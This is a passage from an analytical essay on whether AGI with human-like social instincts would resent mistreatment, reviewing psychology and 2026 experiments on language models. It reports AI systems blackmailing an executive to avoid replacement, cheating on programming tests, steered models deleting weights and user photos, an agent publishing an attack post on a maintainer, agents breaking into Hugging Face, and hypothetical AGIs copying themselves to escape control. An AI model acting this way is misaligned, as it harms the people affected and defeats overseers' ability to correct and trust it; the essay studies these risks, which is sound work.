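The motives in the fourth premise, identity threat and the wish to reciprocate, come from the 2016 chain, and the evidence for them is weak even in humans. Byrnes's account provides an alternative based on anger, in which a person who causes a bad feeling becomes an enemy whose suffering is welcome. Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues offer some support for such a route in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, where they review evidence that people who feel dehumanized can have negative emotional reactions and that hostile emotions can promote the dehumanization of other groups.

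Fixing the AGI's friend-or-enemy setting at "friend" would block this route. The AGI would still feel hurt by disapproval, because that feeling comes from Approval Reward, but the hurt could not turn into pleasure at an enemy's suffering. Whether such a mind would be stable is unknown, since ordinary people can go from seeing someone as a friend to seeing them as an enemy.

Sympathy, one of the two drives that Byrnes wants to keep, can itself lead to dehumanization, even without spite. Seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, and Byrnes points out that one can end the feeling either by helping or by ceasing to see the sufferer as a person who matters. People look away, or decide that the sufferer is unimportant, an automaton, an enemy or doing fine. If a company used an AGI with human-like sympathy to reject thousands of insurance claims a day, the AGI would have a strong reason to start seeing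 the claimants as less than human, even if no one had ever insulted it.

An AGI might also withdraw instead of retaliating, especially if it were confined to a company's servers and depended on the people who used it. It might put less effort into its work or keep what it knew to itself, as some employees do.

For an AGI, however, withdrawal could be as dangerous as retaliation. When an employee resigns, the company can hire someone else, but an AGI that wanted to get away from its users might copy itself to other computers and earn money to pay for them. Byrnes considers such a system out of control whatever its motives, because what happens to people would then depend on its preferences. The evidence that insulted individuals tend to leave is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

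### What else might hold it back

Most people who feel insulted do not become violent, because they also feel sympathy, follow norms and fear the consequences. The fifth premise, that nothing similar would restrain the AGI, has the least support in the human evidence. It relies on Kelman's and Bandura's idea that dehumanization weakens restraint, but in their theory the restraint exists to begin with, and Byrnes's plan is an attempt to build it into the AGI.

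The drives that make people sensitive to disapproval may also make them sorry for what they do. Sznycer (2019), in a paper on pride, shame and guilt, notes that these emotions lie behind reconciliations as well as honour killings and wars. Byrnes suggests how guilt could repair a relationship. If Ahab has hurt Bob, Bob wants Ahab to suffer, but only up to a point. Ahab learns from experience that if he makes himself suffer first, Bob's anger will fade sooner. Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?* describes simulations in which "guilt" was a stable strategy for very simple software agents and increased cooperation between them. These agents follow rules that stand in for guilt but have no feelings, so the result shows only that guilt can be advantageous, not that an AGI would have it.

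Power could undermine these restraints. Byrnes considers whether people follow norms only because there is always some small chance of being caught. A superintelligent AI might eliminate that chance, and he warns that an AI which behaved well only out of fear would wait to misbehave until it had a very good plan. As a sign that power does not always corrupt, he points to Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while governing Singapore for 30 years. He concludes that motives based on pride in one's virtues can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if designers get the setup right.

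An AGI might begin as dependent as the domestic workers in Pietermaritzburg and later become more powerful than its owners. None of the human studies described earlier covers such a reversal of power, and the workers' behaviour does not show what they would have done if they had become more powerful than their employers.

### Whether designers could leave out the dangerous parts

If resentment comes from a few particular drives, designers could omit them, probably without making the AI much less capable. Byrnes observes that the strength of social drives varies enormously between typical people, autistic people and sociopaths, and that people in all these groups can be highly competent.

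The wish for status is harder to remove than the desire for revenge. Byrnes doubts that status is an innate goal, because he thinks it is too abstract for genes to specify. In his model, status-seeking, avoiding blame, enforcing norms and taking pride in one's principles all come from Approval Reward, so designers could not delete the wish for status and keep the pride. They could try to influence which of these tendencies became strong, for example by giving the AGI a love of understanding that developed into pride in telling the truth. In replies to readers of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes attributes the wish to dominate others and the wish for prestige to different drives, so designers might be able to leave out the wish to dominate.

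Fairness poses a similar problem. Byrnes thinks the sense of fairness may develop from the same innate reactions as jealousy. If so, an AGI without jealousy might never envy its owners, but it might also see nothing wrong with an unjust world.

Byrnes expects competition to push companies with generous, cheerful AGIs to replace them with ruthless, selfish ones. A company might also choose a proud AGI because customers liked its personality, and then use it like any other software.

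Omitting a drive from an AI helps only if the behaviour does not arise another way. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that empathy did not have to evolve for its social benefits, because it follows naturally from how brains learn what is rewarding. If he is right, an AI could acquire social reactions that nobody designed, perhaps including resentment. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, as when someone likes feta and dislikes tofu, so a system without an innate drive to care about others would soon learn to tell their pain from its own. On his view, the ability to feel insulted would also have to be built in.

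Another option is to avoid human-like motives altogether. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's principles can be quite alien as long as they lead to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation the AI meets. Such an AI might follow rules against seizing power without caring whether anyone admired it. The essay concedes that this leaves some standard worries unanswered, such as an AI with long-term goals finding a harmful plan that its rules don't forbid.

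### Whether considerate treatment would be returned

If an AGI could reciprocate contempt, it might also reciprocate kindness. Byrnes suggests two reasons people return favours. When Alice helps Bob, he may come to see her as more of a friend and so care more about her happiness. He may also realize that she will regret helping him if he gives nothing back, and dislike the thought of being associated with that regret. An AGI with both friend rewards could return a favour for either reason. The Kosovo experiment suggests that an unexpected sign of respect can have a large effect on people.

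In the safest version of the design, an AGI's setting would be fixed at "friend", and it would regard its users as friends however they behaved. Treating it kindly would therefore make less difference. Better treatment would matter most for a system that could also turn against people.

Users who cared about an AI's feelings would also give it a way to influence them. Byrnes notes that anyone who cares about your wellbeing can be manipulated by the emotions you show. An AGI that noticed people treated it more gently when it seemed hurt would have a reason to seem hurt more often. A company could still be polite to its systems and keep its promises to them, which takes little effort, without giving in whenever one complained.

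### Reasons for better treatment that need no instincts

In a 2024 paper, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and an AGI with different goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by disabling the other, although both would be better off at peace. They recommend giving some AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that each side has more to gain from trade than from war. Their argument does not rely on any claim about hurt feelings.

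As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that peace is worth 3 to each side, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5, being attacked while peaceful is worth 0, and a war in which both sides attack is worth 1 to each. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 6, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it, since 6 is more than 5. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

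Each side's beliefs about the other therefore matter even without emotions. An AI that thinks people see it as equipment to be switched off whenever convenient has reason to expect an attack, and may prepare for one even if it doesn't feel insulted. This argument is simpler than the one based on metadehumanization, because it requires only that the AI has goals it wants to protect.

The argument also has a limit, which Byrnes raises against a related proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. They suggest making AI systems averse to risk, so that the systems would prefer a modest but certain payment to a gamble on rebellion. Byrnes answers that an AI that can act in the world without supervision can take what it wants, so an offer of payment means nothing to it. Legal rights would also mean nothing to an AI so powerful that it could attack without risk.

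Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims consider the interests of the AI systems themselves. They point out that many safety measures, including confinement, surveillance, deception and altering a mind, would raise serious ethical questions if anyone used them on humans or animals. They find a moderately strong tension between making AI safe for people and treating it well, and recommend looking for measures that do both.

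This tension is a practical problem for anyone who thinks that treating an AGI well would make it safer. The measures that protect people from a system they do not yet understand are among those it would be most likely to resent if it had human feelings. Byrnes's favourite plan has the same problem, since it gives a sociable AGI only read access to the world's information and relies on it to advise people who may ignore it.

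### Bryson's case for tools

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argued in a 2010 essay with the deliberately provocative title "Robots Should Be Slaves" that people should keep treating robots as tools. She argued that people should be responsible for what robots do because people design, own and control them. In her view, treating a robot as a person shifts blame away from its maker and diverts care and money from human beings. She added that builders have a duty to make robots that their owners have no obligations to.

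Much of her case stands even if the argument about social instincts is right. She does not claim that people could safely treat a proud and sensitive AGI as a tool, and under her rule nobody should build one. Byrnes appears to share her view of at least one chatbot. Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, tried to help the company's language model LaMDA, and Byrnes cites this as a case of sympathy for something that did not need it.

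Byrnes and Bryson would disagree about what to build next. Byrnes knows of no way to make a powerful AI that pursues its goal single-mindedly and still helps people survive the arrival of other dangerous systems, so he looks to human-like motives to temper that pursuit. He also thinks a brain-like AGI would be conscious whatever its designers intended. If he is right, Bryson's rule might forbid the whole technology. A company that rejected her rule and built such a system would have little reason to expect it to see itself as a tool just because it was sold as one.

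## What tests of current AI systems show

Today's language models learn to predict the next words in an enormous amount of mostly human writing, and their developers then train them to play a helpful assistant. They are not the brain-like systems that Byrnes would equip with social instincts, and nobody has built into them a wish for approval or a switch between friend and enemy. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, compares the assistant to a character in a novel and the model to the novelist. To predict what an insulted customer will write next, a model has to learn how insulted people behave. It may draw on that knowledge when a user insults the assistant.

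Tests of current models are only indirect evidence about whether social instincts would lead an AGI to retaliate. A model that responds to contempt with contempt may be reproducing what people write in such situations, and the reaction may disappear when the conversation ends. A lasting motive would affect what the model does even when nothing in its input mentions the insult. The difference matters less for immediate safety, because a model that only acts out a grudge can still do damage if it can send emails or publish posts.

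### Favouring one's own group

Henri Tajfel, whose social identity theory supplied half of the 2016 model, showed in the 1970s that people favour their own group even when the groups are meaningless. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted his experiment for 64 AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and keep a memory of earlier decisions. They told each agent that it was a student at a school and had it divide points between two other students.

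The agent chose one of 13 columns, each setting the points for both students. In one version, column 1 gave 18 points to the first student and 6 to the second, column 7 gave 12 to each, and column 13 gave 7 and 18. An agent with no preference should choose around column 7. If the first student belongs to the agent's own group and the second to the other group, a lower-numbered column means favouritism. In the other versions, the second student lost either about two points or half a point for each point the first student gained.

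In one condition, all the students were agents, split at random into two groups. In the other, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group was all human. The table gives the average column chosen, with the all-agent condition in the middle column of figures.

| Loss to the second student per point gained | Own group against other agents | Two members of own group | Own group against humans |
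| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.72 |
| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.95 |

When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own group in all three versions, and most strongly where this harmed the other group least. The second row's average of 4.17 means that a member of the agent's own group received about 15 points and a member of the other group about 9. The favouritism also grew over repeated trials, as the agents stored reflections on their earlier choices, although the other group had done nothing to provoke it.

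The agents showed almost no favouritism when the other group was human, with differences of at most about 0.2 of a column, compared with 2 to 4 columns when both groups were agents. But the favouritism could return when the agents doubted that the others were really human. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned from training both a habit of favouring their own side, which is pervasive in human writing, and a separate norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only while the model believes it is dealing with a human.

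This explanation fits the results, but others do too. Tajfel's experiments are famous, so a model may have read about them and reproduced the expected result for two groups of students. It may also have recognized that a test with humans on one side was checking for unfairness to humans. The humans were imaginary and the points were worth nothing. Wang and colleagues say it is unknown whether the bias carries over to real use.

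Nobody demeaned the agents in this experiment, so it tests group favouritism, not how agents respond to contempt. It is still relevant to one premise of the argument about social instincts, that an AGI would see itself as part of a group opposed to humans. The researchers drew that boundary for the agents as plainly as they could, and the agents still did not favour their own side. That is mildly reassuring, though a norm that depends on knowing whether the other party is a person would be less useful to a system that often cannot tell.

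### Models that users insult

In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing how AI systems respond to contempt. In July 2026 they sent eight models harmless requests for help with coding, planning, writing or factual questions, in English and Chinese. Over five messages, an invented user moved from a neutral request through frustration and insults to sustained personal abuse. Each model had 48 of these conversations.

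The researchers counted how often a model said it would not continue, without setting conditions or offering a way to resume. At the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 24 of 48 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, Qwen3 Max in 13 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 10. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 never did, but with only 48 conversations each, their true rates could still be as high as about 7 percent.

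The four models that never left differed widely in how often they were still working at the end. Grok 4.5 still did some of the task in 44 of its final replies and GPT-5.5 in 38. Both Claude models said in every final reply that they remained available, but Opus 4.8 did some of the task in only 8 and Fable 5 in 7. Fable 5 also objected to the user's tone or treatment in 47 of 48 replies, which Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

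This looks like the withdrawal that researchers find among people who feel dehumanized at work. But if the models had simply learned this reaction from human writing, we would expect them to react more alike, since they all learn from broadly similar text. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never left a conversation, while its successor GPT-5.6 Sol left almost a third of them, which suggests that details of later training matter a lot. Gemini's typical exit line was "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", which sounds more like obedience to a user who has had enough than like protest.

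Models also didn't always stick to an announced exit. None announced one in the first three messages, but in four conversations the model said at the fourth message that it was leaving. The test sent the fifth message anyway, and the model repeated that it was leaving in only one of the four. Four cases are too few to prove anything, but a person who had decided to leave would probably be more consistent.

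Insults seem to make models more likely to leave a conversation than a user's frustration alone does. On the same tasks, models left 11 of 96 abusive conversations and 1 of 64 in which the user was only frustrated throughout. Guey and colleagues caution that the abusive and frustrated messages also differed in other ways, such as how repetitive they were.

Three other language models assigned the labels. Human coders agreed with them fairly well on outright exits and less well on softer withdrawal. The larger limitation is that the researchers did not look for retaliation. They had no category for insulting the user back, and they counted a reply as work on the task regardless of its quality, so a model that deliberately wrote faulty code for an abusive user would have counted as cooperative.

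Politeness studies partly test how AI systems respond to disrespect by measuring whether rude requests get worse answers. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) tried eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. It found that impolite requests often led to poorer results and took this as a sign that models reflect "the human desire to be respected" to some extent. *Mind Your Tone* (2025), however, reported that rude wording did better on multiple-choice questions, and attributed this to superficial cues in the prompt.

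A different paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), found that the effect varies between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, did slightly better with moderately assertive requests, polite or rude, than with neutral or extremely rude ones. The paper also reports that ChatGPT 4's accuracy in the 2024 tests was lowest, at 73.86 percent, on the third-rudest level and highest, at 79.09 percent, on the level just above it. If a model were holding back effort from rude users, its accuracy should fall fairly steadily as rudeness increased. These results look more like sensitivity to wording.

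### Models treated as overworked employees

No published study appears to have given language models the metadehumanization questionnaire. The nearest substitute is an experiment on working conditions, described in the newsletter essay *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each model that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarize a technical document.

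They varied four conditions independently:

- Half the models had their work accepted quickly, and half had to revise adequate work five or six times without being told what was wrong.
- Pay was equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip or favouritism towards a system that a human operated.
- The manager was either respectful or curt and hierarchical.
- Half the models read that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

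Afterwards the models rated political statements from 1 to 7. Those that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the system, most clearly in their stronger agreement that "Society needs radical restructuring". Sonnet 4.5 also became more favourable to unions, to redistribution and to the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. The shifts were small, between about a tenth and a third of a point. Sonnet's largest shift still had an effect size (d) of about 0.6, because copies of one model answer so similarly that even a small shift is large relative to the variation between them.

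Pay and the manager's manner made no big difference, which surprised the researchers. The manager's manner is the part of the experiment closest to the human studies, because a curt, hierarchical boss conveys low regard, while a pointless revision mostly conveys bad management. The result is therefore some evidence against the idea that current models respond to being looked down on. But a curt email is only mildly contemptuous, and the researchers did not tell the models that humans in general regarded them as equipment.

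The essay acknowledges that the models may have been playing a role. When a conversation describes a worker whose boss rejects everything without explanation, in human writing the worker would most likely go on to complain. Some of the models' output also identified the situation as a study.

A role like this normally ends with the session, because the work does not change the model itself. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers asked models to write a short note for a future copy of themselves, then gave the notes to new copies that had easy work. On average, copies that read notes from overworked predecessors again expressed less faith in the system, although the notes rarely mentioned politics. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro advised its reader to guard against "the frustration of being unheard".

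In current systems, a grievance would most plausibly outlast a conversation through notes like these, since many agents already keep files about their past work. A grievance stored this way is not a motive in Byrnes's sense, because deleting the file would remove it. But a company that never reads the files would not know to delete it. The experiment measured only stated attitudes, and the researchers plan to study whether such agents also shirk or sabotage their work.

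### Emotion-like patterns inside models

A model's writing may not reveal what drives its behavior, so some researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. To find a pattern typical of each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They could then see when the pattern appeared in other situations, or add it to the activations while the model was working, which is called steering.

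In one test, a language model plays an email assistant at an invented company and learns that an executive is about to replace it with another system and is having an affair. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that an early version of the model blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Steering it towards desperation raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering it towards calm lowered it to zero. The released version of the model rarely resorts to blackmail in this test.

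A little anger made blackmail more common, but a lot led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company. That harmed the executive but destroyed the model's leverage and gained it nothing, so it was closer to revenge than blackmail is. Models trained on human writing can evidently behave spitefully, but here the researchers induced the anger. In the case they describe where anger arose unprompted, a user wanted help getting young people on low incomes to spend more, so the model was not the one being wronged.

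Two other findings affect how to interpret tests that rely on what models say. On programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, a model cheated about 5 percent of the time when steered away from desperation and about 70 percent when steered towards it, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm. A polite answer to a questionnaire would therefore not rule out a similar effect on behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity. The emotion patterns in that activity mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current words, although the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation. An insult could therefore keep affecting the model for as long as it remained in the text the model was reading.

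In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pattern of activations specific to pain, which they define broadly enough to include humiliation and exclusion. In 25 models whose internal workings are open to researchers, they compared activations for sentences about painful situations with those for sentences about fear, anger, misfortune and neutral events. All 25 had the pattern, including those never trained as assistants, so it probably comes from learning to predict human text.

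In test conversations, this pattern responded when someone directed harm at the model but not when the user was suffering. The patterns for fear and negative emotion did the reverse. Of the findings on current systems, this comes closest to an internal sign of the model itself being mistreated. It does not show that the models feel anything, a question Tagliabue and colleagues leave open.

The researchers then steered several Qwen 2.5 models with the pain pattern and offered them buttons to press. Some buttons deleted the user's photos, another model's weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) or the steered model's own weights. The steered models chose these harmful buttons in 51 to 94 percent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 percent without steering. General confusion probably doesn't explain these choices, because steering with a random pattern of the same strength had far less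 effect, and the largest model tested on factual questions answered them as accurately as it did without steering.

Unlike retaliation, these choices had no particular target. The models destroyed their own weights and those of an uninvolved model as well as the user's photos, even when they gained nothing by pressing the button. Tagliabue and colleagues think the pain pattern mainly disrupts the avoidance of harm. This differs from reciprocal dehumanization, but it could still be dangerous if ordinary mistreatment activated the pattern strongly enough. The researchers set the pattern's strength through steering, and that strength may be much greater than an insult would produce.

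In a commentary on the emotion research, Stanford's Luo Lab, a neuroscience group, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains. The same doubt applies to using psychological findings about insulted people to predict how an insulted model will behave.

### How people treat AI systems and what Anthropic has done

Zeng (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,000 English conversations for insults, threats and attempts to coerce a model into breaking its rules. Some models received 13 times as much hostility as others. Most of this gap reflected the kind of users each model attracted, since hostility already differed widely between models in users' opening messages, before the models had replied.

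Attempts at coercion tended to come at the start of a conversation, while insults and threats accumulated as it went on. In 20 of 23 models, users were more likely to turn hostile just after the assistant had apologized. The apology may irritate people, or it may follow a mistake that has already annoyed them. Models that apologized more received less hostility overall, which fits the second explanation better.

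Anthropic announced in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (August 2025) that these two models could end chats in its consumer apps in extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, and described the feature as a precaution with little downside in case their welfare matters. It also cited pre-release tests in which Claude Opus 4 showed a consistent aversion to harm.

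Anthropic thus added the feature mainly to protect the model's possible interests, not because an abused model might retaliate, although it said the feature was also relevant to safety. Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, so an aversion that shows up in a model's choices and statements could also come from that training. The case for the feature does not depend on settling this question, because the feature inconveniences users very little.

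Based on its emotion research, Anthropic proposed that developers monitor the pattern for desperation as a safety measure and examine a model's output more closely when the pattern spikes. It also suggested including more examples of people staying composed under pressure in training text. The company advises against training models to hide emotional expressions, because models might learn to conceal the underlying patterns rather than lose them. Such training would remove the warning signs if a future system did resent its treatment.

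### Incidents in 2026

One incident looked enough like resentment that the press called it retaliation. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used programming library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. PC Gamer reports that the task was open only to human contributors. A post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh then appeared on the agent's website. It included the complaint, quoted by 404 Media, that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". It also included an accusation of gatekeeping, and Shambaugh wrote that it used the language of oppression.

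The sequence resembles the 2016 model more closely than anything in the experiments does. The post described the rejection as a slight to AI agents as a group and attacked the person responsible. Its premise was accurate, since the project had excluded the agent for being an AI.

Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, investigated the post's origins after the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator claimed to have given the agent little guidance and not to have read the post before it appeared. But the agent's personality file called it a programming god and included the instruction "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". An agent that follows such a file will respond to rejection with defiance whether or not the agent has anything like hurt pride.

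Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. If the agent acted alone, he is unsure whether the operator wrote the combative lines in the file or the agent, which could edit it, added them. If the agent added them, a written record would have carried an attitude from one session to the next, as the notes did in the overwork experiment. The agent later published an apology and attacked nobody else, which makes a lasting grudge unlikely.

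The AI Incident Database lists the case as an alleged attack by an agent, and 404 Media warns that in other cases people have passed off their own activity as that of AI agents. One reader of Shambaugh's post wrote that the agent would have said nothing bad about him if people treated AI more nicely, while another wrote that the agent had no feelings to hurt and was copying how people respond online.

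In a larger incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them. An agent with that aim has a reason to break in however well its developers treat it, so better treatment would probably not have prevented the attack.
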